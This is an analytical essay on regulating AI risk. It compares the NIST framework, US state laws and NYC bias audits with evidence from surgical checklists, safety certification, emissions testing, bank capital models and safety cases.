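Tesseract Academy sells checks of this kind, so it benefits when people doubt certificates. It does not identify any firm that obtained a certificate for a management system that existed only on paper. Its findings show that an outsider would struggle to detect such a case, but they do not show that such cases are common.

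### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions, which contain 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes something an organisation should have done or put in place. The examples below apply four of the subcategories to a hospital.

| Function | Purpose | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Govern** | Assign responsibility and set policies | 19 | Keep an inventory of the hospital's AI systems |
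| **Map** | Understand a system, its use and its possible effects | 18 | Decide how much risk the hospital will tolerate, and write it down |
| **Measure** | Test and monitor the system | 22 | Show that the triage software's residual risk is within that tolerance |
| **Manage** | Decide what to do about each risk | 13 | Document the risk that remains for users |

A companion document, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve each subcategory. NIST calls it "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety" and tells organisations to borrow as many or as few suggestions as they find relevant. The Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, deals with systems that produce text, images or other content. According to Dhiman, it covers twelve areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions linked to the four functions.

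In some respects, the NIST framework comes closer to net risk reduction than either the AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001. Organisations that follow it are meant to assess whether their existing safeguards work, estimate the likelihood and size of good and bad effects, and consider workable alternatives that do not use AI. They are also meant to document residual risk, which the framework defines here as the "sum of all unmitigated risks".

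If a hospital applied all this to the triage software, it would record the total harm with nurses alone, with the software, and with the software plus the compulsory second check. The comparison would show that the software reduced harm relative to current practice and that the check increased it.

The definition of residual risk could let a firm undercount harm. Since the second check is a mitigation for missed cases, a firm could argue that the 18 harms from cases the check still misses are not "unmitigated" and leave them out of the sum. That would defeat the purpose, because patients suffer those harms whether or not the firm has tried to prevent them.

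The subcategories also emphasise records much more than limits. About half call for some kind of documentation, but only one says that a system's residual risk should not exceed the organisation's tolerance. NIST lets each organisation set that tolerance, much as the AI Act lets a provider choose its own limit. NIST doesn't inspect or certify anyone, so its framework gives no credit to either a hospital that calculates its total risk or one that has a folder of policies. The first premise therefore does not apply to the framework itself.

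NIST is revising version 1.0 of its framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work in a March presentation, and in August its website still carried a notice that a new version was in progress. NIST plans to update the Playbook afterwards. The removals could affect subcategories such as those on diverse teams and environmental impact, but they would not require organisations to change how they measure risk or set their risk tolerance.

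### State laws that reward following a framework

American states have experimented with attaching legal protection to these voluntary documents. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or using AI for certain purposes, such as unlawful discrimination against people of a particular religion. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it. Firms have 60 days after receiving notice to correct a violation, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $200,000 for each violation that they cannot correct.

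The law protects a firm that discovers its own violation through certain methods. An internal review counts only if the firm also "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Suppose an employee designs a hiring tool to reject applicants of a certain religion. If the firm finds this through an internal review and substantially follows the profile, a court may not hold it liable. If the firm finds it by testing the tool, it has the same protection without following any framework.

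Some firms may overestimate this protection. *Texas 89th Legislature*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker, describes substantial compliance with the profile as a separate defence. Under the statute, compliance is only one condition of the internal-review defence, which also requires the defendant to have discovered the violation.

The Texas defence sensibly rewards firms for looking for problems, but it depends on how the firm found the violation, not on how many applicants the tool rejected. It also gives a voluntary document a role that NIST did not design it for. The profile contains more than 200 suggestions, and the statute does not specify how many a firm must adopt to comply substantially. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a client to go through all of them and record a reason for each one it did not follow, which would turn the profile into a checklist. Because the statute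 refers to the latest version, NIST can also change what Texas firms must do to qualify without any vote in Texas.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, since repealed and replaced, required firms that used AI for consequential decisions about consumers to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a firm could show this by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework. Dhiman notes that the law also recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence. In September 2025, Schellman, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, published an article with a consulting firm on how the two frameworks could help organisations prepare for the law.

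In May 2026, Colorado replaced the law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), which sets requirements for automated systems used in consequential decisions. Lawmakers removed the duty of care, the annual impact assessments, the required risk management programme and the defences, according to the law firm summary *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (Shook, Hardy & Bacon). Firms must instead tell people when such a system materially influences a decision, and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable outcome, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*.

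Colorado therefore no longer gives credit for following a framework, but it does not give credit for lower risk either. If one firm's hiring tool makes half as many unjustified rejections as a competitor's, both firms have the same duties to notify and explain. The difference could still matter under the state's existing rules against discrimination, which it now relies on.

### Questionnaires and mapping tables

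Buyers can turn a framework into a requirement without any change in the law. Dhiman reports that the NIST framework is increasingly an expected baseline among American agencies and in procurement. Bright Defense, a compliance vendor, says that large companies now demand ISO/IEC 42001 when they review suppliers, but it gives no figures and benefits if readers believe it. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that regulators, federal agencies and people suing companies could treat NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity as a "de facto benchmark".

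A buyer with 40 potential suppliers can easily ask each one whether it has a certificate and follows the NIST framework. Comparing 40 estimates of residual risk would take expertise and time, because the suppliers may have defined harm differently or tested on different patients. Yes-or-no questions are a reasonable way to shorten the list, but if the buyer never asks anything else, Firm B cannot benefit from causing a third as many injuries as Firm A.

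Firms that face several frameworks often use a mapping table, or crosswalk, which matches the items in one document with those in another. NIST publishes one that links its framework to ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy counted 281 links in it, with 202 leading to the guidance in Annex B and 79 to the standard's main clauses. None lead to the safeguards in Annex A, which firms have to address in their Statement of Applicability. Annex B follows the numbering of Annex A, so users can usually find the matching safeguard, but software that generates a Statement of Applicability from the table needs an extra step to make that match. The table also uses the final draft of the standard, not the published edition.

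Commercial tables can be more misleading. The Art of Service, a vendor, divides Colorado's 2024 law into 19 controls and tells firms that comply with the law how much of other frameworks they "already cover". Its table gives 32 per cent for the NIST framework, which matches the share of Colorado controls that have a NIST counterpart (6 of 19). Those six controls correspond to only four items in the NIST framework. If those items are subcategories, a firm would have covered less than 6 per cent of the framework's 72.

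Even an accurate table shows only that two documents cover the same subject. Dhiman criticises such tables for making the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework look interchangeable, when they differ in legal force, apply to different things and define risk differently. A firm that has filled in every row may know that it has covered the same topics as its competitors without knowing whether its product is any safer.

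Lists of threats have a similar ambiguity. Huwyler sorts the dangers of AI into nine domains, links them to ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, and offers the result to auditors as an "Audit Checklist". It is meant to help firms calculate their expected losses, and a list can remind them of dangers they would otherwise forget. But when Huwyler classified 133 AI incidents reported in 2025, misuse accounted for 61 per cent and unreliable outputs for 27 per cent. An auditor who gave all nine domains equal weight would spend too little time on the most common problems. Huwyler warns that firms may rarely disclose problems such as bias, so the incident counts are not a reliable guide either. The losses being calculated are the firm's own, such as fines and damage to its reputation, and may differ greatly from the harm to patients.

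### The case for voluntary frameworks

Defenders of these frameworks can argue that firms need a shared vocabulary before they can manage risk. Huwyler describes a "Tower of Babel" in which engineers talk about technical attacks while directors and lawyers want to know about liability. If engineers at Firm B report that a new kind of input confuses the model, the firm's directors need an agreed way to record the danger, decide who will deal with it and check later that someone did.

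The frameworks also give organisations with little experience a starting point. A hospital cannot reduce the risk from AI systems it does not know its departments have bought, so NIST's advice to keep an inventory is useful even though an inventory prevents no injuries by itself. Deciding in advance who can switch a system off is useful in the same way. NIST's framework is flexible, so a small clinic can begin with the few suggestions it can afford. Gierl notes that firms already certified for information security can reuse many of those procedures for ISO/IEC 42001, which lowers the cost.

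A regulator can also check whether many of these duties are met. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a hospital has an inventory and whether a named person has the authority to stop the triage software and knows how to do it. Estimating how many patients the software will harm over the next year could take months, and experts might still disagree.

These advantages are greatest when a regulator or buyer wants to exclude firms that have no risk management. They matter less in a choice between Firm A and Firm B, which both have plenty of it. Buyers could get more from the frameworks by asking suppliers for the record of residual risk that NIST already tells organisations to keep, the risk tolerance they set, and the tests behind the residual risk figure. Firm B would then have a reason to report that its software injures 10 patients per 100,000, though the hospital would still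 have to decide whether to believe Firm B's own calculation.

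## How well checklists and certificates have reduced harm

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started and ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, so neither has a long record of harm to study. Surgery and workplace safety have long records, and researchers in both fields have compared deaths or injuries before and after organisations adopted a standard set of precautions. Some direct evidence about AI comes from New York City, which has required one safeguard, a bias audit, for automated hiring tools since 2023.

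### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Among other things, the team checks that it has the right patient and the right part of the body, that the patient received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and that no needle or sponge is missing.

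Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. In a few operating rooms at each hospital, they studied one group of patients treated without the checklist and then another treated with it, following each patient until they went home or 30 days had passed. The death rate fell by almost half. The WHO estimated that worldwide use of the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and thousands of hospitals adopted it.

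A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals from July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals therefore got credit for using the checklist rather than for their patients' outcomes. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during a three-month period before each introduced its checklist and a three-month period after. They found no statistically significant change in deaths or complications.

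| Hospitals | Operations before / after | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, all eight | 3,733 / 3,955 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Four of the eight, in high-income countries | 1,898 / 1,980 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Four of the eight, in poorer countries | 1,835 / 1,975 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
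| Urbach and colleagues, 101 in Ontario | 109,341 / 106,370 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Ontario's hospitals may have completed the checklist without changing how they worked. They reported using it in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 per cent after that, but each hospital counted its own use, and the province did not require team training. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory. Patients there were much less likely to die than before the checklist was introduced if the team completed all of it, but no less likely if the team completed only part. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because a team may skip steps when a patient is already close to death.

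Ontario's patients also had less to gain from the checklist, since about three in five were outpatients and fewer than one in a hundred died before it was introduced. In the eight-hospital study, the fall in deaths was statistically significant only in the poorer countries. But low starting risk can't fully explain Ontario's result. Among its higher-risk emergency patients, the death rate was 4.5 per cent before the checklist and 4.1 per cent afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

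The first study may have overstated the effect. It had no comparison hospitals, so it couldn't separate the checklist's effect from other improvements that happened at the same time, and its result rests on only about 90 deaths. Every hospital had a local investigator leading the project and support from managers. People also often work better when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues saw similar improvements whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but the teams presumably knew about the project either way.

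The Ontario study also compared only outcomes before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, and it took complications from administrative records, which are less accurate than patients' charts. It found no significant change, but the checklist may still have had an effect, because the figures are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, about 64 fewer patients died in three months.

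Later reviews have not settled whether the surgical checklist reduces harm. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three analyses that each pooled earlier studies. All three linked the checklist to 23 to 25 per cent fewer deaths. But the underlying studies were mostly observational, hospitals with disappointing results may never have published them, and González Mariño rated confidence in all three analyses as "critically low". One of the three found that complications fell most where staff carried out the care the checklist calls for. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that complications did not consistently fall. At a 2017 conference, some of the researchers behind the original study acknowledged "uneven results" across whole populations (*Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*). They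 were describing a South Carolina programme, which they had designed in twelve parts because they thought the checklist worked only if surgical teams changed their behaviour.

The checklist probably saves lives, though in well-equipped hospitals the effect is likely to be much smaller than the first study suggested. Ontario's public scores were little help in finding out where it had worked. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing a checklist and three had significantly more, though some of these changes were no doubt due to chance. By 2013 almost every large community hospital reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations, so a patient could not have used the scores to choose between those hospitals.

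### Certificates for workplace safety

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for how a firm manages health and safety at work, and ISO 45001 has since replaced it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it was used to certify a firm's processes and set no maximum number of injuries. If certified factories have fewer injuries, certification may have made them safer, or safer factories may be more likely to apply.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tried to separate the two effects in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* by combining records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. They obtained records of just over 1,300 American certifications, according to *The Future in Focus* (2022), a podcast by the certification body LRQA about an earlier draft. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven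 to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* says they studied roughly 300 certified workplaces. The Bureau surveys only a sample of workplaces each year, which may explain the difference.

Researchers first looked at injuries before certification and found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek a certificate. They then matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how their injuries changed over time. If a factory went from 10 injuries a year to 7 after certification, while its match went from 10 to 9, certification would be credited with preventing 2 injuries, because the factory would probably have avoided the third anyway. Using this method, they found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent.

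This is good evidence that a process certificate can reduce harm, and it counts against a sweeping version of the second premise. But matching can account only for recorded characteristics. If a factory hires a determined new safety manager who obtains the certificate and repairs the machines, the benefit of the repairs will appear to come from the certificate. LRQA's interviewee, who chairs the ISO committee responsible for the newer standard, mentions smaller Spanish studies in which firms seeking certificates had worse injury records than others. Some firms may apply because they are already safe, and others because they have a safety problem.

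*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 others between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the certified group already had a 14 per cent lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after certification, the difference had barely changed, at 15 per cent. Reportable accidents as a whole did not fall either.

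The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. A firm that wants a certificate has to bring its procedures up to standard before the first audit, so most of the reduction in accidents may happen then. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their results would look the same if safer firms had simply chosen to apply.

Canadian evidence is also mixed. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 firms in an Ontario programme for four years and compared them with similar firms outside it. It found limited evidence that injuries fell overall. Excluding COVID-19 claims, injuries that kept people off work fell by 19 per cent relative to the comparison group in manufacturing and by 8 per cent in larger firms, with no apparent benefit in healthcare, construction or small firms. The *COR Evaluation Report*, on another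 Canadian safety certificate, found that certified firms had 12 per cent fewer injuries that kept people off work between 2001 and 2010, and 21 per cent fewer between 2011 and 2015.

Some certified firms may do little to prevent accidents. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, identified a small group of certified workplaces that reported many safety procedures but few measures to prevent accidents. The researchers thought this could be "window dressing". The survey relied on workplaces' own reports, so it may have missed firms that overstated their prevention efforts.

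If safer firms are the ones that get certified, a buyer can use certificates to find a safe supplier even if certification itself changed nothing. A regulator who makes certification compulsory will get only the improvement that certification causes, which was 20 per cent in the American study and close to nothing in the Danish one. Buyers would also no longer be able to use certificates to identify safer firms, because every firm still in business would have one.

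The American result may not carry over to AI management. Factory injuries are fairly common, they happen on the firm's own premises, and American employers that the government surveys must report them. A firm with a management system therefore has a steady supply of accidents to learn from, but the maker of dosing software may never hear about a patient who received the wrong dose in a hospital.

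### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of an AI rule that gives credit for having a safeguard. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote has had to commission an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

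The audit required by Local Law 144 compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 can still comply with it, though other laws against discrimination apply.

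Few employers appear to have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for these documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues, who kept searching until November 2024, found 116 audits. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, even though an industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies used software to track applicants.

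These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and some applicant-tracking software does nothing the law covers. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The researchers called the result "null compliance", meaning an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

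Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. The researchers calculate that a continuing violation can bring fines of at most about $547,500 a year, whereas a discrimination case can cost much more. Almost all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have withheld them or decided that the law did not apply.

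The published ratios are not very reliable either. Gerchick and colleagues found that many applicants' sex or race was missing from the data, and that tools could often breach the four-fifths rule once those applicants were taken into account. Suppose in their example another 20 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected them all. The ratio would be 0.96 if all 20 were men and 0.67 if all were women.

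The city has done little to find out who should be complying. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied on complaints, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published. New York's State Comptroller then audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the department found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

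The department has promised to be more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more money and staff and a tougher approach to enforcement in general. More employers may publish audits as a result, but the law would still set no minimum ratio.

*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether discrimination against job seekers has gone up or down under the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers responded by avoiding the tools. Whether this protected or harmed applicants depends on whether the tools were more or less biased than the recruiters who replaced them. Nobody can tell, because employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters as a baseline.

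The law is also a cautionary example for people who want to reward results. A selection rate is a measured outcome, and it is a better indicator of discrimination than a list of policies. But the employer decides whether to measure it and gets the same credit whatever the rate is.

### When checking for a safeguard is enough

One hospital in the original checklist study shows how well a safeguard can work. After it introduced the checklist, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and the share with infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Some of the fall may have had other causes, but the case that better-timed antibiotics reduced infections is unusually convincing. Surgeons knew that infection was a common danger, earlier research had found that well-timed antibiotics prevented between 33 and 88 per cent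 of these infections, and the researchers recorded whether patients got them.

Counting safeguards would have hidden this success. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, including the antibiotics, and reported how many patients received all six. At this hospital the figure was zero both before and after the checklist, even though complications fell by about three quarters. At another hospital, in a richer country, 94 per cent of patients received all six steps both before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Greater use of the six steps cannot explain that fall, but better teamwork or closer attention during the study might.

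The second premise, that the presence or number of safeguards is a poor guide to net risk, is therefore too broad. It is true of the number of safeguards, and of safeguards that exist mainly on paper. But the presence of a safeguard is a useful guide when the hazard is well understood, good studies have shown that the measure reduces it, and someone checks that people use it. Ontario's public scores did not meet the last condition, because hospitals reported their own compliance. New York's bias audits address a known danger, but publishing a ratio does not make a tool fairer, and the city could not tell who should have published one. Workplace safety certificates do not guarantee any particular measure, which may be why their results vary so much between countries and industries.

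A dose limit in Firm A's software could pass all three tests. Doctors know the danger of a tenfold overdose, a trial could measure how many overdoses the limit prevents, and a regulator could check hospital logs to see whether staff had switched it off. The regulator could reasonably require the limit without first estimating the software's total risk. The same case would be much harder to make for the firm's ethics board, or for most safeguards on general-purpose AI, since the International AI Safety Report found little evidence of how well they work in real use.

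## How well rules that set results or risk targets have worked

A regulator can check whether software has a required dose limit, but to reward low harm it has to measure harm, and firms have a reason to make that measurement look good. The fourth premise is that firms behave better when regulators credit measured risk than when they credit safeguards, so it matters how regulators in other industries measured risk and how firms responded.

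*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) distinguishes targets for measured results from targets for predicted ones. Limits on diesel emissions rely on measurement, as do limits checked by a monitor in a factory chimney. Bank capital rules and nuclear safety goals rely on prediction, such as computer simulations of nuclear plant accidents that may never happen.

### Diesel engines that passed the test

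American law limits nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from diesel engines because NOx helps form harmful ozone. The manufacturer decides how to stay under the limit. In the 1990s, truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged results from more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque (turning force), according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*.

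The truck engines passed their emissions tests, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alleged that after some time on the open road, their onboard computers changed the fuel mix to improve performance and let emissions rise. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess at more than a million tons of NOx and cite an estimate that this was roughly what another 65 million cars a year would have produced. The extra pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. In 1998 the leading manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then the EPA's largest settlement.

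The manufacturers denied that they had installed illegal "defeat devices". An article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, argues that the engines met the EPA's standards on the EPA's own tests, using electronic controls that the agency had approved. If so, the case is an even bigger problem for supporters of results rules, because firms can defeat the purpose of a target without breaking the law.

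Volkswagen's cars detected when they were connected to laboratory equipment for an emissions test and ran cleanly until it ended, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. This continued for nearly seven years, and regulators found out only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road. Coglianese and Nash report a $14.7 billion judgment against the company.

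The estimate for trucks measures pollution above the legal limit, not above what engines would have emitted with no limit, so it doesn't show that emission limits were useless. A safeguard rule, such as one requiring a pollution-control device, might have done no better, because software could have turned the device down once the inspector had left. The weakness was that firms knew exactly when and how regulators would measure emissions.

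A test can also lead firms to unsafe designs when they are not trying to game it. The first American airbag standards used a crash-test dummy the size of an average adult man, so manufacturers designed airbags that inflated fast enough to protect a man that size. Airbags that inflated that fast killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later required tests with dummies of several sizes.

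A strict target can also take away the freedom that results-based rules are meant to give companies in how they comply. When the EPA cut its NOx limit for diesel engines by nearly 90 per cent in 2007, most manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters because no other technology available then could meet the limit, according to the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*.

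### New Zealand's leaky homes

Rules that set results can be vague or precise. Coglianese and Nash give the example of plants growing beside a railway. A vague rule says they must not become a fire hazard or block the view, while a precise one says they must stay at least three feet from the track. The vague rule covers more dangers, but the railway and the inspector may disagree about whether a bush breaks it.

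In the early 1990s, New Zealand adopted a broadly worded building code. It required outside walls, for instance, to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, but let builders decide how. Many used smooth sealed cladding over untreated timber, with no drainage gap behind the cladding. Water that got in could not drain away, and the frames rotted.

The Regulatory Review reports that leaks and mould affected up to nearly 90,000 buildings, and describes the performance-based code as a contributing cause. The National Academies committee says enforcement failed because the standards were too vague for regulators to make sure buildings met them. The delay before leaks appear must have made this worse, since a wall that will leak in five years can look sound when an inspector approves it.

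A supporter of regulating by measured risk could fairly say that New Zealand never tried it, because the building code stated a result but didn't require anyone to test how a wall would perform over its lifetime. The builders may not have been gaming the code either, since many presumably believed their walls would stay dry.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Bank regulation is the closest parallel to rewarding AI developers for a low risk estimate. A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Regulators require a minimum amount, and banks generally try to limit how much they hold. Under the older rules, a German bank that lent a company €100 without security had to hold about €8 of capital, regardless of how risky the company was.

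In 2007 Germany introduced an international standard, Basel II, which let banks replace the flat capital charge with one based on their own models. The main input was the estimated probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant the bank had to hold less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank first had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year.

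Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked these estimates against what happened to the loans from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the models, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the estimates determined a single bank's capital for some of its loans but not yet for others.

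Behn and colleagues compared different banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default, made in the same year. These estimates should be similar, but they were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement than when they didn't.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. The estimates that counted averaged 1.8 per cent, but 2.1 to 3.0 per cent of the loans they covered defaulted each year. Those that did not count averaged 2.6 per cent, and 1.9 to 2.6 per cent of the loans they covered defaulted each year.

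Banks understated risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. Under the Basel formula, a small cut to a low risk estimate saves much more capital than the same cut to a high one. The table divides the loans whose estimates counted toward capital requirements into four equal groups.

| Bank's estimate of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100, using the estimate | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
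|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed about €34.7 billion (76 per cent) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates of default risk for the same company.

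The recession of 2009 does not explain why the banks' risk estimates were too low, because the same banks did not underestimate risk on loans where the estimates had no consequences for them. The banks also charged an average of 8.8 per cent interest on the loans they reported as safer and 7.9 per cent on the others, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The errors were worse for loans made after the reform. The banks did not simply lower their estimates for existing loans when the new rules began to apply, a change that supervisors would have noticed.

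Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud and cannot rule out a more innocent explanation, the "winner's curse". The bank whose model is most optimistic about a company may offer the best terms and win the loan. Each bank then lends to the companies whose risk its own model underestimates, and so holds too little capital even if nobody intends to mislead the supervisor.

The approved models predicted which borrowers would default better than the models still awaiting approval did, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. AI regulators could similarly accept a firm's evidence that its new dosing software is safer than the old version without accepting its claim that the new version injures only 10 patients in every 100,000.

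The study is strong evidence that a reward can distort an estimate, but it is only a partial test of the fourth premise. It compares modelled risk with a flat charge, not with a list of safeguards, and it does not account for the benefits of the extra lending that followed. Behn and colleagues also doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too.

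Regulators have since taken back some of the banks' discretion, though they disagree about how much. The EU is phasing in a minimum, the "output floor", which will apply in full in 2032, according to Mondaq's *Splintering of the International Capital Framework*. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, puts the floor at 72.5 per cent, so if the standard method produces a figure of 100, a bank's own models cannot bring it below 72.5. An American proposal from March 2026 would stop banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its new capital rules.

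### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

In July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen recommended requiring every operator to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. An operator has to identify what could cause a major accident on its platform, explain how it controls each danger, and satisfy the regulator before it starts work.

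This regime is a management-based rule on the National Academies' grid, although people often describe it as one that sets goals. It also supplements more specific rules, such as the requirement that a platform's lifeboats have places for 150 per cent of the people on board.

British officials review each safety case in detail, then spend days on the platform talking to workers and managers and watching the work to see whether it matches the document. Britain and Norway, which has a similar system, have fewer than 500 installations between them, and each employs a relatively large expert staff. The American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities when the National Academies committee studied it. The inspectors made over 20,000 inspections a year, mostly with checklists, and sometimes visited several facilities in a day.

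No British platform has had an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. Such accidents were rare before then too, so their absence is only weak evidence that the rules worked. The committee adds that many offshore firms work in several countries and already had safety management systems, which makes it hard to tell what any one country's rule changed.

Counting smaller accidents doesn't reliably measure the risk of disasters, because the two can have different causes. *One size fits all?* (Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik, 2017) points to Norwegian passenger shipping, where personal injuries fell while ship accidents increased. If a regulator had rewarded shipping companies for reducing injuries, they would have earned rewards while the risk to their ships was growing.

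The British armed forces also adopted safety cases, with a much worse result in at least one instance. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it. Many of the people who worked on the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

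How well a safety case works depends on the people who look for faults in it. The Nimrod's safety case may not have looked very different from one for an oil platform. But the offshore regulator had its own experts and could reject a weak argument, whereas the organisations behind the Nimrod's safety case mostly wanted to finish it.

### Nuclear safety goals

Nuclear regulators came closer to setting a target for total risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident or from cancer. Since nobody can measure such a small addition, the NRC also uses a benchmark of serious damage to a reactor's core at most once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The NRC uses these goals to guide its decisions, but does not require each plant to prove that it meets them.

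Engineers estimate the rate of core damage by listing the chains of failures that could cause it, working out how likely each chain is, and adding up the results. Studies of American nuclear plants usually predict a rate lower than the benchmark.

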